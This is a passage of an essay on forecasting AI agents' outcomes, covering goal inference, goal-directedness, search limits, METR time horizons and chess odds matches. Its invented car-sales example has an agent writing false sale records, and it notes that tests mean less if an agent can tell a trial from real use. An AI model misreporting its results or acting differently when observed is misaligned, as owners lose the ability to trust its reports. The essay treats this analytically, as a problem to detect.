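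A proxy aim weakens the forecast much more. If we know only that the AI counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, B's worst case drops to 0.9 × 0.81 − 1 = −0.27, and the observer can no longer rule out A. This is because the AI might also count every patient who doesn't recover as a success. If we also knew that it counts at least 90% of real failures as failures, the worst case would be about 0.73 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.38, and the observer could rule out A again. So when we check an agent's aim, we need to look at how it treats failures as well as successes.

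The bounds on the forecast become tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments, or if the observer knows something about which causes are at work. But some questions stay open however much behaviour we observe. For example, one common definition calls a decision fair if it would have served the person equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't show whether the agent believes a decision is fair in this sense.

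### Whether there is a stable aim at all

So far we have assumed that the agent has a single aim and we only have to find it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat having an aim as a matter of degree. For a candidate aim, they describe how an agent with that aim would behave at each level of skill if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these descriptions predicts the agent's actual behaviour than random guessing does.

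In their example, there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best description also says 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing 50% each way gives −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. (A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices depend on the cheese just as much.)

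MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score depends heavily on which aims we consider. Any agent with completely fixed habits gets the highest score for the "aim" of doing exactly what it does. A means can also look like an end, because an agent that can affect a distant result only through some intermediate step will seem at least as directed towards the step as towards the result. The score can also change with the circumstances. The researchers suggest that interventions might separate true aims from those that merely happen to fit, but they leave this for later work.

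Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition and get a more specific aim that fits the same behaviour. The aim is even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one turns away, it might be bluffing, or it might just have a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness only measures how well a particular model fits the system.

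They are also sceptical about finding aims inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and found that other classifiers, given only a network's raw weights, could do no better than chance at telling which task it had learned. This experiment seems weak, because the weights determine everything that such a network does. The information must have been there, even if these classifiers couldn't extract it. (In a language-model agent moving around a grid, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes did recover a rough internal map with the goal on it.)

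The argument about cheese is stronger, but we can often make a forecast despite it. If a shop sells only one kind of cheese, we can predict what a customer will buy without knowing whether they would have preferred another. We only need to choose between two possible aims when they lead to different results in the case we are forecasting. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using these measures as practical tools, as long as people are open about the assumptions.

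An agent might also fail to pursue *any* aim consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving language models the same tasks over and over, usually at least 30 times each, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

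They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty didn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained models of various sizes to imitate a step-by-step optimization procedure, and here too, bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

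Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures to look more like industrial accidents and less like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. I think their results support this only in part. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance, and a better model has an error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance. The share doubles from 40% to 80%, but the variance halves.

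Different actions can also serve the same aim, as they do for any good regulator. This isn't a problem for the software tasks, where the team checked which tests the repaired program passed. But for open-ended safety questions, the team measured how much the text of the answers varied, so two different answers that served the same aim would count as variance.

The choice of tasks matters even more. The researchers believe these models were trained towards essentially the right targets, and they worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent repeatedly missed the displaced coins in much the same way, which shows that bias can dominate even when the reward is right.

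Separating bias from variance is still useful in practice because the two kinds of error need different remedies. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. An agent that has already sent an email or a payment usually can't average over several attempts. A forecaster should therefore be less confident about long tasks with many irreversible steps, even if the agent seems to have the right aim.

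### "Sell the car" or "record a sale"

In the invented car business, the agent's aim might be to sell the car or just to record a sale. If the agent also recorded its late and cheap sales, 188 of its 200 jobs ended with both a sale and a record. These jobs fit both aims equally well, like the training levels with the coin at the end. Only the 12 jobs where the car didn't sell can help distinguish the two aims, and the agent recorded a sale in 3 of them.

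The other nine jobs are good evidence that the agent wasn't simply aiming to record sales, provided that it could have written a false record at any time. The three false records are evidence that it wasn't simply aiming to sell cars, unless they were honest mistakes. For example, a buyer's payment might have bounced after the agent recorded it.

To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that an agent with the selling aim would record a false sale by mistake in 5% of its failed jobs, and that one with the recording aim would do it in 80%. The chance of exactly 3 false records in 12 is then about 1.7% for the first agent and 0.006% for the second. This favours the selling aim by about 300 to 1, but neither aim fits well. An agent that tries to sell the car and, when it fails, records a sale a quarter of the time would produce exactly three false records with a probability of 26%. (This explanation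 has a head start, because we took the "quarter" from the same 12 jobs.)

Such an agent might have a stable aim with a fallback, like recording a sale if the deadline is close and there is no buyer, or it might just behave inconsistently when a job goes badly. Twelve jobs are too few to tell which. They are consistent with a long-run rate of false records anywhere from about 5% to 57% of failed jobs.

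The record also doesn't show how much harm this will do when conditions change. So far, only 3 of 191 recorded sales (1.6%) have been false. If the market slumped and half of the cars didn't sell, an agent that still recorded a sale in a quarter of its failures would write false records in 12.5% of all jobs. One recorded sale in five would then be false, even though the agent's aim hadn't changed.

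The owner can learn more by arranging some failures. The owner can have every test buyer drop out, and repeat this trial at least 30 times to see whether the false records cluster near the deadline. A more direct test is to cancel a buyer's payment after the agent has recorded the sale, and make sure the agent gets the bank's notice. An agent that is trying to sell the car should correct the record and advertise again, while one that is aiming only for a record has no reason to do anything. Everitt and colleagues designed a similar test for language models, in which a tower of blocks falls partway through the job and the model can rebuild it or give up. The owner's results would be less informative if the agent could tell a trial from a real sale.

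As long as conditions stay the same, the owner's 84% forecast for the money holds under all of these explanations, because it is based on actual sales rather than the agent's records.

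## Allowing for limited search

Even an agent with the right aim can't consider every way to sell a car or continue a game of chess, so real agents rely on bounded search, which means choosing among only as many plans as time and computing power allow. An agent that has looked at a tiny share of its options has almost certainly missed the best one. This hardly matters for most forecasts, because a good plan is enough to get a result like "sold for $8,000 in time".

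### Why a small sample is often enough

Suppose an agent has a million possible plans, draws *n* of them at random and carries out the best one it has drawn. Let *q* be a share of the plans at the top, such as the best 5%. A single draw misses this group with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The agent's choice therefore falls in the top *q* with probability

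1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 100 draws and *q* = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Although the agent has looked at only one plan in 10,000, an observer can be almost sure that it will carry out one of the best 50,000. But the observer can say very little about which one. The most likely choice is the best of all the million plans, and even that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, because the agent has to draw it first. So Vingean uncertainty can arise even when the agent isn't brilliant, as long as it can compare plans.

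The number of draws an agent needs depends on the share of plans that fall in the outcome class, not on the total number of plans. To have a 99% chance of drawing a plan in the top 5%, the agent needs 90 draws. For the top 1% it needs 459, and for the top 0.01% about 46,000. If only one plan in 10,000 would sell the car in time, an agent that draws 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one.

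Real agents usually start from plans that have worked before rather than drawing plans at random, so they do better than the formula predicts. But an agent whose 100 plans are all variations on one bad idea will do worse.

### What more computing power adds

The board game Hex offers some evidence that a strong program's search behaves a bit like these random draws. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In the broad range between random and perfect play, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time.

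Jones points out that a simpler game gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player who draws 200 numbers against an opponent's 100 has a 2/3 chance of winning. Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence, and it isn't exact. The fitted curve for Hex implies that a program with ten times its opponent's computing power wins about 95% of games, compared with 10/11, or 91%, in the simpler game.

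Jones found that the computing power needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, so enough computing power for one problem can be far too little for a slightly larger one. Results on small boards still predicted those on larger boards well. Jones also varied the search during play, from 1 position to 512. More search made a trained program stronger up to a point, and ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. A forecaster therefore can't judge an agent by how long it thinks before acting, because training may have reduced the amount of search it needs.

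Later work found similar regularities, with exceptions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2022 paper on curve-fitting, accurately extrapolates Jones's results on search during play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) derives a scaling curve from Connect Four and Pentago but cautions that the curve may not describe Go, chess and shogi. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in checkers and the African game Oware rose with network size and then fell. The largest networks improved on late positions, which come up often in these games but matter little, and got worse at important early ones. A bigger version of an agent will usually do better at the same job, but this needs to be checked.

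### When the agent misjudges its own plans

The formula for random draws assumes that the agent can tell which of its plans is best. In practice, it has to estimate their values. Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the plan the agent picks has an average estimated value of about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of this estimated value is error, and the plan's true value is about 1.8.

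| Size of the errors, relative to real differences between plans | How good the best of 100 looks | How good it is on average |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2.6 times as large | 7.0 | 0.9 |

With equal errors, the chance that the chosen plan is actually in the top 5% drops from 99.4% to about 56%. Each of the agent's estimates is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours plans the agent has overestimated. When an agent expects a plan to go very well, the forecaster should expect a less good result, especially if the agent chose from many plans.

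The last row of the table may be closer to some real tasks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave language models pairs of machine-learning programs and asked which would perform better, without letting the models run them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. With normal errors as large as the real differences, an agent would pick the better of two plans 75% of the time. A score of 61.5% corresponds to errors about 2.6 times as large as the differences. (This translation is rough, since the team left out pairs that were too close to call, and newer models may do better.)

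An agent can often avoid the problem by trying things out. Zheng and colleagues also built an agent that used these predictions only to discard weak candidates, then ran the rest. It converged six times as fast as a standard agent and performed 6% better. But trials only help where they take few resources and can be undone. The invented car-selling agent can test two adverts against each other, but it can't hand over the car as a trial, because it might not get it back.

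Some errors are worse than normal noise. Suppose, in the same invented example, that one enquiry in 100 comes from a fraudster who offers more than any honest buyer, and the agent can't tell fraudsters from honest buyers. If the agent takes the best of 10 offers, it has about a 10% chance of picking a fraudster. With 100 offers the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If being cheated means losing the car, the owner is better off with an agent that considers only 10 offers.

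### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Search is also limited in depth. A chess program might look six half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one side, and find that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Giving up a rook would delay this until the eighth half-move, which is beyond its search, so the sacrifice seems to save the queen. The program makes it and loses both pieces. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. Programmers reduce it by searching further in positions where captures are still pending.

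The invented car agent could make the same mistake if it planned only three days ahead. Suppose a buyer is about to withdraw, but a $300 repair they have asked about might keep them interested until next week. Losing the sale then would fall outside the agent's three-day plan, so the agent pays for the repair. The buyer withdraws anyway.

Even very strong programs search only so far ahead. An online essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. People can easily see that it is a draw, but the chess engine Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until the search gets close enough to the draw that the rules impose after 50 moves without progress. Stockfish's rating is still more than 800 points above the human record. One commenter explains that such positions are rare, and that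 detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. So a forecaster who rightly trusts an agent's overall record may still need to make an exception for one recognizable kind of situation.

In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and other researchers discovered artificial games in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, an effect known as game-tree pathology. In a small example of how this can happen, each player always has two moves. A player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win, and a player in a losing position has none. A program judges whether a position is won or lost. It is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent.

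If the program evaluates the positions right after each of its two possible moves, and picks at random when their evaluations are equal, it finds the winning move 90% of the time. If it instead searches two half-moves further, through the opponent's reply and its own next move, and evaluates the positions there, it finds the winning move only 83% of the time. Searching another two half-moves lowers this to 73%.

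The errors grow because the program assumes each side will choose the move that looks best. When both of a player's moves lose, the chance that the program mistakes at least one for a win is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, nearly double the original 10% error rate. On the opponent's turn, the same effect can make the program mistake a win for a loss. Looking ahead also corrects some errors, but in this game it adds more than it removes.

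*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes later work by Nau and others that found lookahead pathology wasn't widespread in real games, although it did occur in parts of chess and in some variants of kalah. The effect was strongest when there were many moves, neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and the program's judgement had only a few grades, such as "won" and "lost". In an experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a program played pathologically if it could recognize wins only at the end of the game, but not if it could recognize them at various points along the way.

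In 40–50% of the winning chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move threw the win away, a feature chess shares with the small example. But similar chess positions tend to have similar values, so the errors of a search aren't independent, and this seems to protect chess programs. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology in the kind of search that AlphaZero uses, in artificial games modelled partly on chess. Their proof is narrower than their experiments because it requires a setting that makes the program search good and bad moves almost equally.

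Dealing with people through an open channel may be more like a Pokémon battle than like chess. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program that ranked 33rd in the world at Pokémon battles. For each extra turn it looked ahead, the program had to guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the outcome of random events. Its developers concluded that looking too far ahead made its decisions worse, so they had to find a suitable number of turns. An agent that negotiates with buyers also has to base guesses on earlier guesses. A long, detailed plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent will get a good result, and a habit of replanning after every reply is probably better evidence.

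### When the forecaster can see the plan

Sometimes a forecaster needs to know an agent's next actions, for example to stop it before it does something harmful. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how much seeing inside the agent helps to predict them. The tests used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

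The team trained four agents:

- MuZero uses a learned model of the puzzle to search through possible moves.
- Thinker also has a learned model, but has to learn for itself how to plan with it.
- DRC has no such model, but behaves as if it plans, and does better when it has more time to compute.
- IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, the researchers trained separate neural networks to make two kinds of forecast. The first was of the agent's next five actions, and it counted as correct only if all five were right. The second was of whether the character would stand on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The tile had no effect on the puzzle or the reward. The researchers trained the networks on up to 50,000 steps of play and tested them on another 10,000.

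Given only the current position and action, the forecasting network predicted all five of MuZero's next actions correctly 40% of the time. When it was also given MuZero's plan (the line of moves that its search had explored most), accuracy rose to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy for each single action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Some errors remained, partly because MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan. Thinker's plans improved action forecasts about as much, and both agents' plans made the event forecasts much better. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the agent's internal activity helped moderately with actions and not at all with the event, probably because the event involved a tile that didn't affect their reward, so training didn't lead them to track it.

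Chung and colleagues also trained a model of the puzzle, simulated DRC and IMPALA acting in it for five steps, and gave the result to the forecasting network. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model copied the real puzzle almost perfectly.

That is rarely possible outside a game, so the team made the models worse in three ways. They used a much smaller model, randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions, or displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. Forecasts of actions generally suffered less when they relied on a plan than on simulation. A plan made with a poor model still shows what the agent is likely to do, but an agent simulated in a poor model may meet strange situations and behave in ways it never would in reality. Neither method was consistently better at predicting the event. The researchers suspect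 that a poor model often got the event itself wrong, in which case knowing the actions didn't help.

The study doesn't test whether results are easier to predict than actions, because the team scored the two forecasts differently and the event, reaching the blue tile, had nothing to do with the agent's aim. If the event had been "the agent solves the level", the forecaster could have relied on the agent's skill, as the airport passenger does. To predict an event that the agent is indifferent to, the forecaster needs to know both the agent's route and its surroundings. The study also covers only one puzzle, and its tests with worse models used only one trained agent of each kind.

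When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, anybody can read what seems to be its plan, but the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to forecast the original's behavior from a single run. The copy estimated how likely the original was to give the same answer again and, in a separate task, how much the answer depended on each part of the question. The team got the correct values by running the original ten times on each question, and ten times on each version with a part removed.

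The trained forecaster's estimates of consistency for the small model Qwen3.5-2B had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true values, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and random guesses about 0. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning but had not been trained on this model's behavior, scored only 0.22 and 0.27. The forecaster also did better at estimating how much the answer depended on each part of the question, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6.

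Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their results for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for consistency, where hiding the reasoning from the forecaster cut the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For the other task, hiding it made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.71). The forecasters also did poorly at first on three datasets they hadn't trained on, with correlations for consistency of 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. Some extra training raised these to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19.

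These were small models answering questions, not agents with tools. The forecasts also concern whether an answer is *stable*, not whether it is right.

### Why long tasks are harder to predict

The longer a task is, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. The traveller who misreads the map at one fork in a hundred, and never turns back, has an 80% chance of still being on the right route after 22 forks, and a 50% chance after 69. More generally, if an agent fails at a constant rate λ and can't recover, it completes a task of length *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, divided by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is

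ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

So the first is about a third of the second, whatever the failure rate.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured both lengths for many models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on the tasks. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If its failure rate had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

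One reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an AI. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that an agent fails about once an hour on half of its tasks and once in 1,000 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon would then be about 31 minutes and its 50% horizon about 5 hours 15 minutes, which is close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a forecaster may learn more from a task's type than from its length, though it doesn't prove that the mixture is the right explanation.

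The measurement method also accounts for part of the gap. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that an error in its older calculations generally made the 80% horizons too short. A few failures on very easy tasks also strongly affect the fitted curve. When the analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then at least 0.22, much closer to a third.

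After correcting the error, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. The margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours, but METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or longer, according to METR's (2026) announcement of the current set, and none takes more than 30 hours. The best agents may well be able to do much longer tasks, but these tests can't measure how reliably.

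METR's horizon figures also can't support very high confidence on short tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks and depend heavily on the method. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes if we assume a constant failure rate and keep the 50% horizon, but about 7 seconds if we extend METR's type of curve through the 50% and 80% figures.

The horizons also come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Still, a 12-hour horizon on software tasks is not grounds for expecting the same from an agent that has to navigate a car-sales website.

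The 14-day deadline in the invented car sale doesn't make it a 14-day task, since a person might do the work in six hours. For this job, the record of 200 earlier sales is much better evidence than any general horizon. The result is harder to predict for an unusual car that takes twice as much work. If the agent's failures come at a constant rate, its success rate would fall from 84% to 0.84², or about 71%. If most failures come from a few kinds of car that it can't sell at all, the extra hours would matter much less, and the owner should find out which kinds.

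## Judging who will win: what games show

When an agent faces an opponent, the forecaster has to compare the two sides, because the opponent is trying to stop the agent and can answer a good move with another. This differs from a task that is merely harder than usual, such as selling an unusual car. Games are the best place to learn how to make this comparison, because they come with exact theorems and long records of who beat whom.

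### Matching pennies and the value of a game

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. If the coins match, the first player wins $1 from the second. If they differ, the second wins $1 from the first. If the first player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win 60% of the rounds. Either player can be exploited this way if they depart from 50/50, so both should choose heads or tails with equal probability.

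The next move is then as unpredictable as a choice between two options can be, but the average result is exactly $0. Unlike Vingean uncertainty, this unpredictability doesn't come from the player's skill, since a player who decides by tossing the coin doesn't know the next move either.

The $0 is the value of the game, meaning the result that each side can guarantee itself on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game with finitely many strategies has such a value, as long as one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game) and the players may randomize. If *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies and *E*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average winnings, his minimax theorem states that

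max over *x* of min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*)

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee winning, even against an opponent who knows *x* and makes the best possible reply. The right side is the least that the second player can limit the first player to winning. Because the two are equal, we can forecast the average result between two perfect players without forecasting their moves. We can also forecast that no superintelligence will average more than $0 against a fair coin.

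The coin-tosser is guaranteed to break even only on average. Each round is still a toss-up, and after 100 rounds the total will usually be within $20 of zero. Tossing a coin also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's weakness. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, the coin-tosser still averages $0, while a player who always shows heads averages 20 cents a round. But that player could lose heavily if the opponent noticed.

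Chess has no hidden information and no chance, so perfect players don't need to randomize. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 result implies that exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The usual modern proof works backwards from the final positions. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise.

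Two perfect chess players would therefore get the same result every time, even if their moves varied. Zermelo's theorem doesn't identify whether that result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and for chess nobody knows. For checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that perfect play leads to a draw (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). But real players make mistakes, so we need to know how they have done before to forecast their results.

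### Forecasting from ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess federations use. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Somebody who doesn't know how the pieces move can use two ratings to forecast a score of about 91–9 in a match of 100 games. The formula leaves the number of draws open, since 91 wins and 9 losses give the same score as 82 wins and 18 draws.

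Upsets do happen. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a young Thai player's win, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn's defeat of the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If we assume Esipenko is rated 2700, roughly where the elite begins, the formula gives Liukasemsarn an expected score of 0.8%. Underdogs should score about eight points in 1,000 such games, and the games in which they score are the ones that make the news. Young players also often improve faster than their ratings do. One upset is therefore little evidence against the ratings, but it is a good reason not to treat a 99% expected score as certainty.

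### What a queen is worth

The value of a game is its result under perfect play, and ratings are based on games in which both sides start with the same pieces. An AI agent may be much more skilled than its opponents but have far less money, access or time. Chess players can measure this trade-off between skill and resources by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts with pieces missing. On the traditional scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

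In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish at various odds. He estimated his own rating at 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game, though he notes that it is crude for gaps this large.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Nominal points | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
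| Knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| Rook | 5 | First win after about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | Won about half |
| Queen | 9 | Won 9 out of 10 |

With an extra queen against Stockfish, titotal avoided complications and traded pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

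A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it made far less difference because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then, Stockfish had normally won back most of the lead. So a forecaster who compares two sides' resources should ask how soon each side can use them. Using them also takes skill. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

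Titotal concluded that a large enough lead in resources beats any amount of skill. However, Stockfish wasn't a fair test of skill, because it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. Like the coin-tosser in matching pennies, it protects itself well but doesn't exploit an opponent's weaknesses. A program that is a queen down will lose to perfect play whatever it does, so to win it has to choose moves that a human is likely to answer badly, even if a perfect player would refute them.

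### Programs trained to play from behind

Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built programs that do this. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker, but it worked poorly with several pieces missing. According to *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network sometimes played as if missing bishops were still on the board.

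Specially trained networks did much better. Kaufman describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, as does his fellow developer Kolby Mcgowan. One network starts with pieces missing and plays against another that imitates human play, and the two never swap sides. After 100,000 to 500,000 such games, the first network has learned which positions people tend to misplay.

The search also had to change. More search made the older odds programs stronger only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. With enough computation, the search found the perfect reply to each trap and rejected the trap, because the program wrongly modelled the opponent as someone who would find that reply too. *Search-contempt* (2025) proposes stopping the search from refining its model of the opponent beyond a certain point. This added about 150 rating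 points in online games against people.

In November 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reported an unofficial match between Leela and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Leela played without a knight and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result for a program under these conditions was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters. Leela scored 83%, compared with Komodo Dragon's 33%, although the opponents were different.

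In faster games, even the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, lost with an extra piece. He lost a blitz series 14–2 with an extra knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), and lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, a deficit of about 6 points. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3 minutes per game, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. In more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters at the slower speed, Leela performed at about 2614 on the international chess federation's (FIDE's) classical scale, which is above the average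 grandmaster.

Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player to beat the program overall at this speed. He won 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up lost 25–32. Xiong's score is weak evidence that he is stronger than the program, because a player exactly as strong as the program would do at least that well about one time in five, ignoring draws.

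Titotal, an amateur, won half his games against Stockfish when it was missing two bishops, which is also nominally 6 points. The conditions weren't the same, but it seems clear that his results were due more to the assumptions built into Stockfish than to the limits of skill. A forecaster who tests whether an agent can overcome a disadvantage should first check that somebody has trained or prompted it to try.

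### What the odds games leave open

The figure of 2614 compares Leela with its opponents' *classical* ratings, but the games were blitz. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove little because players so easily overlook something simple, and he wanted games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that it is hard to recruit titled players for long games with small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He expects Leela's performance to be several hundred points lower in long games.

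There is some evidence on this from a club event in Israel in November 2025, with 90 minutes per game and 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. We can run the Elo formula backwards to see how strong a player would normally score this well:

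2166 + 400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29) ≈ 2321

The same program at the same odds had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players, so the slower speed seems to have helped the humans by about 600 points. The project's rough rule is that a point of material is worth 70 rating points, which makes this nearly as much as a queen. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups of players were very different and many of those in Jerusalem were juniors whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Even so, none of the humans won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

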